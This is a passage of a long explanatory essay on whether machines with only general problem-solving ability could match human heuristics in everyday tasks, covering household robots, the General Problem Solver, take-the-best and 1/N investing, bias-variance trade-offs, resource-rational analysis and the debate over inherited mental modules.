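# Whether general problem-solving ability can match human heuristics in everyday tasks

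## The argument and the terms it uses

People cook in unfamiliar kitchens, cross roads and run small shops with little deliberate calculation. General problem-solving ability, by contrast, consists of methods such as search, planning and inference, which apply to any problem and contain no knowledge of a particular domain. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and psychology have long disagreed about whether a machine with that ability alone could match people at everyday tasks, and how much computation it would need. According to one sceptical argument, people rely on evolved shortcuts and quick responses drawn from experience, and a machine without them would have to work out each situation from scratch, using far more computation. No single author has stated this argument in full. Different people hold different parts of it, and a person can accept one part without accepting the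 rest.

Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen is the standard example. A guest walks to the sink, because most people keep the kettle near a tap, and opens the cupboard above it to look for a mug. If that cupboard holds plates, the guest opens the next one. Each move relies on a heuristic, a rule or learned response that quickly gives a good enough answer by ignoring some of the available information. The guest never considers the fridge magnets, or whether closing a cupboard affects the mugs inside.

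Suppose the job goes to a planner, a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading from the present state of the world to a desired one, with no prior information about kitchens. It needs a list of objects, a list of possible actions, and a world model, which is an internal representation that predicts the result of an action. If the kitchen holds 30 movable things and the robot can do five things with each, there are 150 possible moves at every step and 150¹⁰, or about 6 × 10²¹, possible sequences of ten steps. Almost none of these sequences produce coffee. A sensible planner wouldn't try them all, but it needs some basis for choosing the kettle over the tea towels, and nothing described so far provides one.

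Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, made the coffee-making task well known. In ABC News' *Three Minutes With Steve Wozniak*, he went through the steps: getting into the house, taking a wrong turn and coming back, finding the kitchen, and spotting what might be a coffee machine. He predicted that no robot would ever make a cup of coffee, and he was wrong. The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* reports on one that does it in a busy kitchen. Jacobs's *The age of household robots might finally be here* describes Memo, a wheeled robot from Sunday Robotics that makes espresso. It fills the filter holder, tamps the grounds with controlled force, locks the holder into the machine, sets down a cup and starts the brew. Wozniak's reasoning has held up better than his prediction. He said that a person has spent 10 or 20 years learning what the task takes,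 and that a robot would have to learn it too, by watching people, because nobody could program it in.

### The five premises

Set out in order, the argument has five premises.

1. People handle everyday tasks with cheap heuristics.
2. People inherit much of this equipment.
3. People deal with new cases by fast interpolation, which means blending their responses to similar cases already met, and machines lack this ability.
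4. Without such shortcuts, a machine must model its surroundings, at prohibitive cost.
5. A general learner, meaning a system that starts with little domain knowledge and acquires it from data or experience by one broadly applicable method, cannot acquire equivalents at acceptable cost.

Psychologists who study simple decision rules defend the first premise. Their best-known example is take-the-best, which chooses between two options using the first cue that distinguishes them. In *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, the data scientist Herbert Roitblat reaches the same premise from Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. He argues that AI research has mostly imitated the deliberate kind, though the automatic kind may matter as much or more and may be harder to build. He also gives a version of the third premise, in which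 a child who once had cotton candy at the zoo concludes that every zoo visit will include it. The habit of making such hasty inferences may also be what lets people learn so much from one or two examples.

Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby are the main proponents of the second premise. In machine learning terms, they hold that people are born with strong priors, which are assumptions a learner brings to a task before seeing any data from it. Wozniak, by contrast, credits a person's skill at making coffee to two decades of learning and doesn't mention genes in his remark.

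The fourth premise depends on whether "prohibitive" means that modelling a kitchen is intractable or just that it requires a lot of computation. A problem is intractable if the time or memory needed to solve it grows explosively with the problem's size. If modelling a kitchen is intractable, faster computers will barely help. If it just requires a lot of computation, the premise will eventually stop being true as computers improve. The frame problem, which is the difficulty of specifying everything that an action leaves unchanged, is the classic reason to suspect that the task is intractable.

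The argument depends on some premises more than others. The premises about heuristics, inheritance and interpolation are claims about people, except for the added claim that machines cannot interpolate. All the claims about people could be true even if machines did well by other means. The argument fails without premise 5. If a general learner can acquire its own shortcuts without excessive resources, it needs laborious modelling only at first, much as a learner driver thinks about every gear change for a few weeks. The inheritance premise is the least necessary, and mainly gives a reason to believe premise 5. If evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to find these shortcuts, a machine that starts without them has a lot to learn.

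### Three readings of "only general ability"

The phrase "only general ability" can describe three quite different machines, and much of the disagreement comes from people picturing different ones.

One is the planner from the coffee example, which has methods for search and inference but no domain knowledge. Premises 1 and 4 are enough to decide its case. If people avoid calculation and the planner cannot, then whether it can match them depends on how much calculation the task requires. Premise 5 does not apply, because the planner does not learn.

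Another is a machine that starts blank but is allowed to learn. Inheritance now matters a good deal, because the machine has to get from experience whatever people get at birth. So do interpolation and the resources that learning requires (premises 2, 3 and 5). The resources that modelling requires are a problem mostly at the start, before the machine has any experience to draw on.

The remaining candidate is a model pretrained on human data, which means that before starting the task it has learned from a large body of text, images or recorded movement that people produced. Premise 2 is much weaker against such a model, because recordings of people reaching for mugs reflect human instincts even if none were built into the machine. Premises 3 and 5 still apply, because the model may not interpolate well and somebody has to pay for the pretraining.

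The performance of a model trained from scratch can be a poor guide to that of a pretrained model of the same design. The robotics company Figure tested a humanoid robot in 30 homes it had never entered, where it had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, a model pretrained on recordings of human behaviour completed 56 per cent of whole tasks, while an otherwise comparable model trained from scratch completed 9 per cent.

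The main question is whether a general method can acquire everyday knowledge, such as facts about towels and beds, and what resources that takes. A defender of the argument can object that a pretrained model already has this knowledge, so it no longer has only general ability. That is correct as a point about terms, but it reduces the argument to the claim that a machine that knows nothing about kitchens does badly in kitchens, which hardly anyone disputes.

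Roitblat makes a better objection in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025). He argues that present models carry an "anthropogenic debt" because people choose the training data, the network's architecture, the training task, the measures of progress and the prompt, while the machine only adjusts numerical parameters. Games such as chess suit computers because they are well structured, with a known starting state, a fixed set of moves and a definite test of success. Many ordinary problems have none of these, and Roitblat thinks a person usually supplies the structure before the machine begins. Running a shop, for example, is an open-ended task, meaning one with no fixed procedure, no complete list of relevant facts and often no clear end.

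General problem-solving ability does depend on human design, but this is less damaging to the argument than it looks. Designers choose an architecture once and then use it for millions of tasks, and people also learn most of their methods from other people. The dependence would be a bigger problem if people had to structure the task again for every new kitchen. HomeBody, a system from Stanford University and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), gives some evidence on that. It uses OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to control a humanoid robot in a kitchen the robot has not seen before. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports that when a person asked for forgotten medicine, nobody told the robot where the tablets were. It searched the pictures it had stored while exploring, found the right drawer and opened it. The researchers had supplied five skills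 in advance, including grasping and opening drawers, but the model worked out much of the particular job. They have shown two tasks in one laboratory kitchen.

### Five measures of efficiency

"Cheap", "prohibitive" and "acceptable" all describe resource use, but the argument includes no unit for measuring it. There are at least five candidates: data, actions, computation (with the energy it uses), elapsed time and money. Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Action efficiency is how few moves in the environment an agent needs to complete a task, regardless of how much it computes between moves. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, scores action efficiency directly.

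A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose two robots make coffee in unfamiliar kitchens. One plans everything on the spot, while the other has trained on demonstrations and mostly reacts. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Planning robot | Trained robot |
|---|---|---|
| Data | none | 5,000 demonstrations |
| Actions per cup | 25 | 40 |
| Energy for computation, per cup | 500 watt-hours | 5 watt-hours |
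| Elapsed time per cup | 45 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Money | $6 per cup | $20,000 once, then $1 per cup |

The planning robot needs less data and fewer actions than the trained robot, but it uses more energy per cup and takes much longer. Their total costs for *n* cups are equal when 6*n* = 20,000 + *n*, at 4,000 cups. The planning robot is cheaper below that number and the trained robot is cheaper above it. The trained robot costs $21 a cup for 1,000 cups and $1.50 a cup for 40,000. This is an example of amortisation, which means doing slow computation or training once so that later answers come quickly. People also amortise when they learn to make coffee as children and use the skill for years afterwards.

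HomeBody is a real example of the same split. It needed no training data from the kitchen it worked in, but it first had to build a digital copy of the room. That took time and ran up fees for a model that costs up to $50 per million output tokens (fragments of text). The robot stands still while the model computes, and the researchers sped up parts of their footage fourteen-fold.

Whether a person or machine has "no data" depends on what one counts. GPT-6 Astra had seen nothing of that kitchen, but it had trained on a vast amount of other material. The coffee-making guest hasn't seen the kitchen either, but has Wozniak's 10 or 20 years of experience. Somebody also has to produce the data. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a worker, Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee so that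 humanoid robots can learn from it. Anyone comparing people and machines has to specify whether childhood, evolution, pretraining and Flores's work count.

### From general methods to specific knowledge

AI researchers tried to build something close to the planner without domain knowledge. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon presented the General Problem Solver at a conference in Paris in June 1959, and their paper appeared the next month in the magazine Computers and Automation. The program worked on any problem expressed as objects and operators, where an operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. Its main method, means-ends analysis, was to compare the current object with the desired one, find the most important difference, and apply an operator that reduces differences of that kind. If the operator could not be applied yet, the program worked on making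 it applicable as a new problem, using the same method.

In the paper's illustration of the method, a parent wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference between the present state and the goal is distance, which a car can change. The car won't start because it needs a new battery, and a repair shop has batteries. But the shop's staff don't know that the parent needs one. This is a difference of communication, which a telephone can remove, so after five steps the parent has something to do right away.

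They called the program general because it kept its problem-solving methods separate from the subject matter, so that the same methods could serve logic, trigonometry or algebra. But they had to supply the subject matter themselves. For symbolic logic, they provided twelve operators, six kinds of difference ranked by importance, and a table showing which operators affect which differences. The nursery example depends on a similar table. "Cars change distance" and "repair shops have batteries" are facts about one society's way of life, and means-ends analysis cannot solve the problem without them. In *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), a survey of Newell's career, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom list among the program's weaknesses its need for a programmer to formulate each problem. They point out that much of the insight in solving a problem lies in knowing which operators and which features of the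 situation to include.

Newell later described the trade-off in terms of weak and strong methods. A weak method, such as means-ends analysis or hill climbing (repeatedly taking whichever step improves matters), needs little knowledge of the problem and so applies almost anywhere. A strong method uses specific knowledge to reach the answer quickly, but applies to few other problems. In a 1969 article that Bennett and Dietterich discuss in *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, Newell hoped that every method would turn out to be an improvement on the weakest one, generate-and-test, which repeatedly proposes a candidate and checks it.

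Bennett and Dietterich show how such an improvement can work. To solve an equation such as *x* + 3 = 10, a naive program tries whole numbers one after another and checks each. Someone who knows algebra rearranges the equation and gets 7 at the first attempt. The knowledge has moved from the test into the generator, so nothing is left to check. The result is less flexible, because the naive program can attempt a different equation if someone changes the test, whereas the rearranged equation can only produce 7. Kitchen heuristics are similar. They are fast because someone, or some earlier process, has already eliminated the bad candidates.

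In *A Universal Weak Method*, Laird and Newell suggested that weak methods may be the basic methods of all intelligent systems, and that the resulting behaviour depends on how much the system knows about the task. On this view, an intelligent system need not outgrow weak methods, because its competence depends on both general ability and domain knowledge.

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argue that a system performs at a high level "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". They call this the Knowledge Principle. Their main example is Dendral, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Valence rules cut these to 14,715,814, and heuristics for reading a mass spectrum cut them to 1,284,792. First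 principles of chemistry removed only about 16 per cent of those, leaving 1,074,648. The programmers then added rules of thumb for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data, which left one structure.

That last step added a new kind of measurement as well as new rules, so the improvement was not due to the rules alone. Even so, Dendral's designers had asked chemists how they avoid searching, and using the answers had the same effect as running the search on a machine about 43 million times faster.

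In the same paper, Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules were enough for competence in many useful specialist jobs. They put ordinary shared knowledge, such as that water flows downhill or what happens to drivers who fall asleep, at many hundreds of thousands of items, perhaps a few million. They warned that without this background, a program for diagnosing skin disease might decide that a rusty car had measles. They concluded that people deal with surprises by falling back on more and more general knowledge and by drawing analogies with distant experience, which is close to premise 3.

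The Knowledge Principle supports premise 4 of the sceptical argument, at least for a machine that has only general methods. It does not establish premise 5, because a machine's need for a great deal of knowledge does not determine how it could acquire that knowledge. In 1987 people usually entered knowledge by hand, one rule at a time, which Lenat and Feigenbaum themselves called laborious.

### Must a generalist lose to specialists?

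Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of AI, raised a broader question in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an essay under discussion online by August 2014. He asked whether generality itself requires so much computation that any generalist a computer could run would be far worse than a specialist. He set aside the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that no method does well in every possible environment, because nobody needs a machine that copes with all of them. But he wondered whether something similar might hold for the environments people do care about.

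Armstrong listed three replies and doubted each. Engineers could build a generalist by networking specialists, but the trouble people have with computers suggests that very different intelligences may not fit together. They could build a machine that is good at writing sub-programs for specific jobs, but general programming ability might already require general understanding. Or they could approximate AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment, which no real computer can run in full. The approximations people had built by then were not very effective.

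He also gave a toy model in which a mind scores from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and its power is the product of the three scores. A balanced mind at (10, 10, 10) has power 1,000, one at (20, 20, 5) has 2,000, and a lopsided one at (100, 5, 5) has 2,500. If all three take equal effort to build, the lopsided one gives the most power for that effort. If minds also combine badly, so that joining (100, 5, 5) to (5, 100, 5) yields only (21, 21, 5), the combination has power 2,205, less than either had alone.

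The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption about effort. If (20, 20, 20) took the same effort as the others, its power of 8,000 would far exceed theirs, and the model provides no evidence of how much effort each actually takes. Armstrong presented it as an illustration of how generality *could* fail, and said he remained convinced that general intelligence was possible.

Armstrong based part of his case on the fact that, since 1956, researchers had made great progress in narrow areas and very little in general intelligence. That claim is now dated. OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra mainly as a model for operating computers and said hardly anything about robots, but within weeks the model was running a robot in a kitchen. In HomeBody, the general model determines what should happen and where, and a separate program on a gaming laptop computes how the arm moves, so it is also a small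 working example of the networking that Armstrong doubted.

In the strongest objection to the essay, a commenter pointed out that people took up chemical engineering and programming long before evolution could have produced a specialist in either, which is odd if generalists are so inefficient. Armstrong answered that a little understanding and planning may be enough to achieve a lot, and that human society took a long time to build up its power. Another commenter suggested that the nearest thing to general intelligence might be a module for acquiring skills, which has no great ability in any domain but produces specialised modules as they are needed. Such a machine could make specialists instead of having to outperform them, and its success would depend on the resources each new one required.

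## Why simple rules can beat fuller calculation

Psychologists have found that a simple rule sometimes gives more accurate answers than a method that uses all the available information. This matters for premise 1, which says that people handle everyday tasks with heuristics that take little computation. If these heuristics were only a poor substitute for calculation, the premise would give the sceptic little support, because a machine with enough computing power could calculate and do better.

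Herbert Simon, one of the creators of the General Problem Solver, proposed in the 1950s that people satisfice, meaning they look for a good enough option instead of the best one. Someone hunting for a flat sets an aspiration level, such as two bedrooms within half an hour of work, and takes the first flat that meets it. Sometimes satisficing is the only practical choice. Chess has an optimal sequence of moves, but no person or computer can find it, as Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) point out in *Homo Heuristicus*. Setting a sensible aspiration level may still take a lot of deliberation, as Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) note in *Simple heuristics*.

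Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the person's computing ability as the other. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has spent much of his career studying the structure of tasks. He uses the term "ecological rationality" for the idea that a rule is good or bad only relative to an environment.

Knowing less can sometimes lead to better judgements. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, asked 26 Chicago students which German cities they had heard of. In about 80 per cent of comparisons between a city they recognised and one they didn't, the recognised city was larger. Suppose someone recognises half the cities and knows nothing else about them. In about half of all pairs, that person can pick the familiar name and be right 80 per cent of the time. In the rest, they have to guess and are right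 50 per cent of the time, which makes 65 per cent overall. Someone who has heard of every city but knows nothing else about them has to guess every time, and so is right only 50 per cent of the time. Choosing the familiar name works because people hear more about big cities, and it would fail for a quantity unrelated to fame.

### Catching a ball

Richard Dawkins once wrote that a person catching a ball behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations. Gigerenzer and Brighton reply that there is no evidence that brains do this, and that in experiments players rely on simpler rules. The simplest is the gaze heuristic, which works once the ball is high in the air:

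1. Fix your gaze on the ball.
2. Start running.
3. Adjust your speed so that the angle of your gaze stays constant.

Keeping the gaze angle constant leads a player to a falling ball because the ball's horizontal distance from the player equals its height divided by the tangent of that angle, so the distance shrinks in step with the height. At 45 degrees, a ball 20 metres up is 20 metres away, and by the time it has dropped to 2 metres it is 2 metres away. The player can meet the ball without working out where it will land or accounting for its speed, its spin, the wind or air resistance.

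While the ball is still rising, the player needs a different third step, running so that the image of the ball rises at a constant rate. Suppose the ball moves horizontally at speed *v* and lands after *T* seconds. Without air resistance, its height at time *t* is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and its distance from the landing point is *v*(*T* − *t*). The height divided by the distance is *gt*/(2*v*), which grows steadily with time, so a player already at the landing point sees a steady climb. If the climb speeds up, the ball will land behind the player, who should run back. If it slows down, the player should run forward.

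To catch a ball, a planner with a world model would have to estimate the launch speed, launch angle and wind, then compute a trajectory. A human player keeps adjusting running speed to hold the angle of gaze constant. Dogs do much the same when they catch a Frisbee, as do bats and dragonflies when they hunt. The rule takes little computation only for an animal that can already track a moving object while running, and Gigerenzer and Brighton think heuristics generally draw on such evolved abilities.

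### Deciding on one reason

Take-the-best, the rule introduced earlier for choosing between two options, also has three parts: the person goes through the cues in order of validity, stops at the first one that distinguishes the options, and chooses the option it favours. A cue's validity is how often the option it favours is correct, counting only the pairs it distinguishes. Gigerenzer and Goldstein calculated validities for the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 people. In pairs where only one city had a football team in the top league, that city was larger 87 per cent of the time, so the football cue's validity is 0.87.

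Here are four of their nine cues, with the real values for three cities.

| Cue | Validity | Dortmund | Düsseldorf | Essen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has been an exposition site | 0.91 | yes | yes | yes |
| Team in the top football league | 0.87 | yes | no | no |
| On the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | yes | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | no | yes | no |
| *Population* | | *599,055* | *575,794* | *626,973* |

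To decide whether Dortmund or Düsseldorf is larger, take-the-best first checks whether each city has held an exposition. Both have, so it checks football next. Dortmund has a team and Düsseldorf doesn't, so it picks Dortmund, which is correct. It never reaches the last cue, which favours Düsseldorf. Tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each city, gives a tie at three each. Between Essen and Dortmund, take-the-best again picks Dortmund because of football, but Essen is larger by about 28,000 people.

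Gigerenzer's group expected take-the-best to lose a little accuracy in return for its simplicity. When they asked audiences of decision theorists to guess, the usual answer was that it would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than multiple regression, a standard method that gives every cue a weight and takes account of how the cues overlap. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested this on 20 datasets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They fitted each method to part of the data and then tested it on the part it had not seen. Todd and Gigerenzer give the averages:

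| Method | Cues used | Correct when fitting | Correct when predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weights | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist (cues in random order) | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression did best on the data used to fit it, but it lost nine points on new data, while take-the-best lost four. That left take-the-best three points ahead. This lead is modest, and the figures are averages over very different tasks, but take-the-best used less than a third of the cues.

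### Equal shares

Investment is a harder test because economists have worked for decades on optimal methods. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for showing how to divide money between assets, given their average returns, volatility and how they move together. He split his own retirement savings equally among the options, a rule known as 1/N.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N, which divides money equally among N assets, with 14 optimising models on seven datasets of monthly returns. They scored each strategy on its return relative to risk, the certain return an investor would accept in its place, and how much trading it required. No model was consistently better than 1/N. They also calculated that Markowitz's basic method would need about 3,000 months of data (250 years) for 25 assets, and about 6,000 months for 50, before it could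 be expected to beat 1/N, whereas in practice analysts use 5 or 10 years.

*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), an earlier draft of the same paper, shows how the optimising method goes wrong. Suppose two assets both have a true average return of 8 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, and they move almost perfectly together. The right division is half and half. If the analyst mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent, this small error makes it look like a large opportunity. The method then recommends putting 635 per cent of the money into that asset and paying for it by selling the other one short, at −535 per cent.

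Kirby and Ostdiek challenged this result in 2012, arguing that the optimising models had been given target returns that differed from 1/N's return. When they set the target equal to 1/N's return, the Markowitz approach beat 1/N on most of the same datasets, according to *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (2025). Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the original study with data up to 2023. More strategies beat 1/N on particular datasets than before, but none did so on every dataset and measure. Equal division is therefore a strong rule for investors with little data, but other strategies can beat it.

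### Why ignoring data can reduce error

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results with a standard formula from statistics, which divides the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

If one method is applied to many samples from the same source, its bias is the gap between its average answer and the truth. Its variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Noise is the unpredictability of what is being predicted, which no method can remove.

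Suppose a new bakery sells an average of 50 loaves a day, with a standard deviation of 20. The owner doesn't know the average and can estimate it in two ways. One is a trade rule of thumb, "assume 45". It is always 5 too low, so its squared bias is 25, but its variance is zero because it never changes. The other is to average the sales so far. This has no bias, but if one day's sales don't affect the next, its variance after *n* days is 400/*n*. After four days that is 100, four times the expected squared error of the rule of thumb. The two methods have the same expected squared error after 16 days, and after 100 days the average is far better, with an expected squared error of 4.

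A flexible method can fit the data it was given better than a simple one and still predict new data worse. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London. More flexible curves matched the 30 days better, but beyond a certain point they predicted the other days worse. Gigerenzer and Brighton also ran an artificial version in which they knew the true curve. There, a curve too simple to have the right shape predicted better than a very flexible one that could have matched the true curve exactly.

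Take-the-best keeps variance low by ignoring the overlap between cues. Nine cues form 36 pairs, and a small sample gives little information about how each pair overlaps, but take-the-best needs only the order of the nine cues. When the researchers changed the rule to account for overlap, ranking each cue by how well it predicts after the earlier ones have failed to decide, its accuracy on the city task fell to about the level of the more complex methods.

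Simple rules work well with short records and erratic customers, which small shops usually have. Experienced retail managers often treat a customer as lost after nine months without a purchase. In a 2008 study by Wübben and Wangenheim, this rule identified inactive customers more accurately than a complex statistical model of buying habits. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) point out that such a rule has only one number to estimate.

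The advantage shrinks as data accumulate. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) reanalyzed a set of house prices from the 1999 tests. Take-the-best beat regression when both learned from 20 examples, but lost when they learned from 100. But on the German cities data, Henry Brighton found that take-the-best stayed ahead of several machine-learning methods at every sample size he tried.

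How well a simple rule works also depends on the relative weights of the cues in the environment. If the cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the last three together can't outweigh the first, so using only the best available cue gives the same answer as adding them all up. With weights of 4, 3, 3 and 2, they can, and stopping early may miss evidence that would change the answer. Even when the weights suit a simple rule, it may not do best. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment in which take-the-best had no bias but still performed worse than the version that allows for overlap between cues, because take-the-best had higher variance.

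DeMiguel and colleagues expect optimised portfolios to beat an equal split when the data go back a long way, the true best portfolio is much better, and there are few assets. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) likewise finds that leaning towards equal weights helps most over short horizons, while optimised weights become more competitive over longer ones.

### Systematic errors and the choice of rule

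Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built a research programme on the mistakes that heuristics cause. In one experiment they asked people whether each of five consonants, K, L, N, R and V, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in the third position, but two-thirds of participants chose the first for most of them. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to the availability heuristic, by which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

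Gigerenzer and Brighton object that the five letters are unusual, since most consonants are more common in first position. When Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested a wider range of letters, neither the number of words people could recall nor the speed of recall predicted their judgements. A broader complaint is that labels such as "availability" and "representativeness" are too vague to test. Psychologists have used representativeness to explain both why gamblers expect a run of reds to end and why basketball fans expect a run of baskets to continue. Kahneman and Tversky answered that researchers can measure representativeness in experiments without defining it in advance.

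Gigerenzer has the stronger argument about vague labels, but the errors are real even though they are poorly explained. A gambler who bets on black because black is "due" gains nothing by it. Premise 1 can still be true, since it requires only that heuristics work well enough in ordinary settings.

A bigger problem for the premise is how people know which rule to use. *Cognitive success* notes that no method of learning from experience is best in every situation, so people have to match the method to the situation. If that takes careful reasoning, the calculation has only moved to an earlier stage. Gigerenzer and Brighton reply that what people remember often determines the choice. A visitor to Wimbledon in 2003 who had heard of Andy Roddick but not of his opponent, Tommy Robredo, could use little besides recognition, which correctly favoured Roddick. For unfamiliar tasks, they describe a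 cautious variant of take-the-best that waits until two cues favour the same option. They admit that the selection process is far from fully understood, and finding good rules in the first place may be computationally intractable.

### Heuristics as extreme assumptions

Parpart and colleagues make the most precise objection, which concerns the claim that throwing information away is an advantage in itself. They start from ridge regression, which chooses a list of cue weights *w* to minimise

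‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + *θ*‖*w*‖²

where *X* holds the cue values and *y* the outcomes. The first term measures how badly the weights fit the data, and the second penalises large weights. In Bayesian terms, the penalty *θ* is the strength of a prior belief that the weights are close to zero. When *θ* is zero, the method is ordinary regression.

The first model also assumes that the learner knows which direction each cue points in, so that having a football team can only count in a city's favour. As the prior grows stronger, all the weights shrink towards zero, but their ratios approach one. Only the ratios matter when comparing two options, so in the limit the model counts every cue equally, whatever the data, which is the tallying heuristic. A second model has a prior that suppresses only the information about overlap between cues, and in the limit it becomes take-the-best. Both heuristics are therefore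 Bayesian inference with an infinitely strong prior.

A range of models with moderately strong priors lies between regression and the heuristics. On all 20 datasets that had made take-the-best famous, the best-performing model came from this middle range.

In the bakery example, after four days, an estimate that gives 80 per cent weight to the rule of thumb and 20 per cent to the sales average has an expected squared error of 20, compared with 25 for the rule alone and 100 for the average alone. But to find the best weights, the owner needs to know how wrong the rule of thumb is likely to be.

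Gigerenzer and Brighton claimed that people would gain nothing from more complex strategies even if thinking took no time or effort. Parpart and colleagues' results count strongly against that claim. The results don't show that people should give up heuristics, because the comparison ignores how much computation each method needs, and Parpart and colleagues accept that their intermediate models may be intractable for a brain. The results also raise a possible problem for premise 1, which is that heuristics may fit people's choices well only because they resemble something more sophisticated that the brain does. The contests between methods can't settle this, since they measure how accurate a rule is, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein assumed for their simulations that people use take-the-best.

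### Counting the cost of thinking

Resource-rational analysis, which the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths developed, puts the cost of computation back in. A rational agent, on this view, uses the algorithm with the highest value of

expected utility of the resulting action − cost of the computation

Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, presents resource-rational analysis as a more precise form of Simon's idea, similar to the AI researcher Stuart Russell's proposal of bounded optimality. Simon held that people can't reach the perfect strategy, and resource-rational analysis adds a way to pick the best of those they can reach.

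Griffiths uses the trade-off between bias and variance to explain why people overestimate the chance of shark attacks and plane crashes. Suppose a person judges a risky action by imagining a few possible outcomes. With Russian roulette, imagining outcomes at their true frequencies is dangerous because the gun fires only one time in six, so a few samples may easily miss the bullet. It takes 38 samples to bring the chance of missing it below one in a thousand. A better method is to imagine outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by the size of their consequences. If death counts as 1,000 times worse than surviving is good, the bullet comes up in more than 99 per cent of samples, and the person declines almost at once. This method biases people towards overestimating rare disasters, but it greatly reduces the variance in their judgements.

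On this view, people do have systematic biases, as Kahneman and Tversky argued, but a biased method can still be sensible, as Gigerenzer argued. The view's weakness is that the answer depends on how much time and effort each computation takes the brain, which is hard to measure. Limited computation also doesn't explain every poor choice, as Griffiths agreed when the political scientist Robert Axelrod pointed out that people eat too much sugar even after being told that it's bad for them.

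Griffiths also partly answers the question of how people choose their rules. Deciding which computation to do next is itself a decision problem, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, can in principle solve it. If so, a machine could learn when to start and stop computing.

### What a machine can copy

A computer can follow all of these rules. Todd and Gigerenzer require a heuristic to be precise enough to run as a program, and a competent programmer can write take-the-best in a dozen lines. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) includes ready-made code for both take-the-best and tallying. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski, 2019) treats take-the-best as a strategy that a program can infer from training data, so people don't have to supply the finished rule. A machine can even improve on it. *Robust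 priors for regularized regression* describes a method that first fits a heuristic, then runs a regression that stays close to the heuristic's answer unless the data support a different one, much like the baker's blend.

Premise 1 may well be true of people, but machines can follow simple rules too, often using less computation than an elaborate model would need. Such rules therefore give people no lasting advantage.

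The harder part is supplying the knowledge the rule depends on. In the 1999 tests, using the cues in the right order raised accuracy by six points over using them in random order, and even the random-order version required knowledge of which way each cue pointed. A planner with no information about Germany has no reason to use football teams as a cue. A machine that learns can estimate how reliable each cue is by counting examples, and a pretrained model may already have learned from text that big cities tend to have big clubs. To use the gaze heuristic, a robot must be able to keep a small, fast object in view while running across uneven grass, and the rule's three lines don't provide that ability.

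## How much of human skill is inherited

A machine can copy a rule like take-the-best, but it also needs the knowledge the rule works on. According to premise 2, people inherit much of that knowledge, along with much of the mental equipment for using it. The sceptic's argument holds only if people inherit a lot and a machine could not easily get the same things some other way. Most of the research concerns only how much people inherit.

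### The case against a blank mind

In *Origins of domain specificity*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) argue that a human mind with only domain-general mechanisms could not have evolved. A domain is a type of problem, such as finding food or choosing a mate, and a domain-general mechanism applies the same procedures to every domain. Our ancestors had to behave well enough in every important domain to leave descendants, and Cosmides and Tooby think general mechanisms could not have achieved this. They conclude that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms, often called modules.

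The philosopher Richard Samuels objects that "domain-general" has two meanings. Both describe a mechanism that works on any problem, but in the first it starts with no knowledge, and in the second it can use inherited knowledge about particular domains. Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, calls the second the Library Model, because the mechanism uses specialised bodies of knowledge as a reader uses books. He thinks Cosmides and Tooby have ruled out only the first kind of mechanism.

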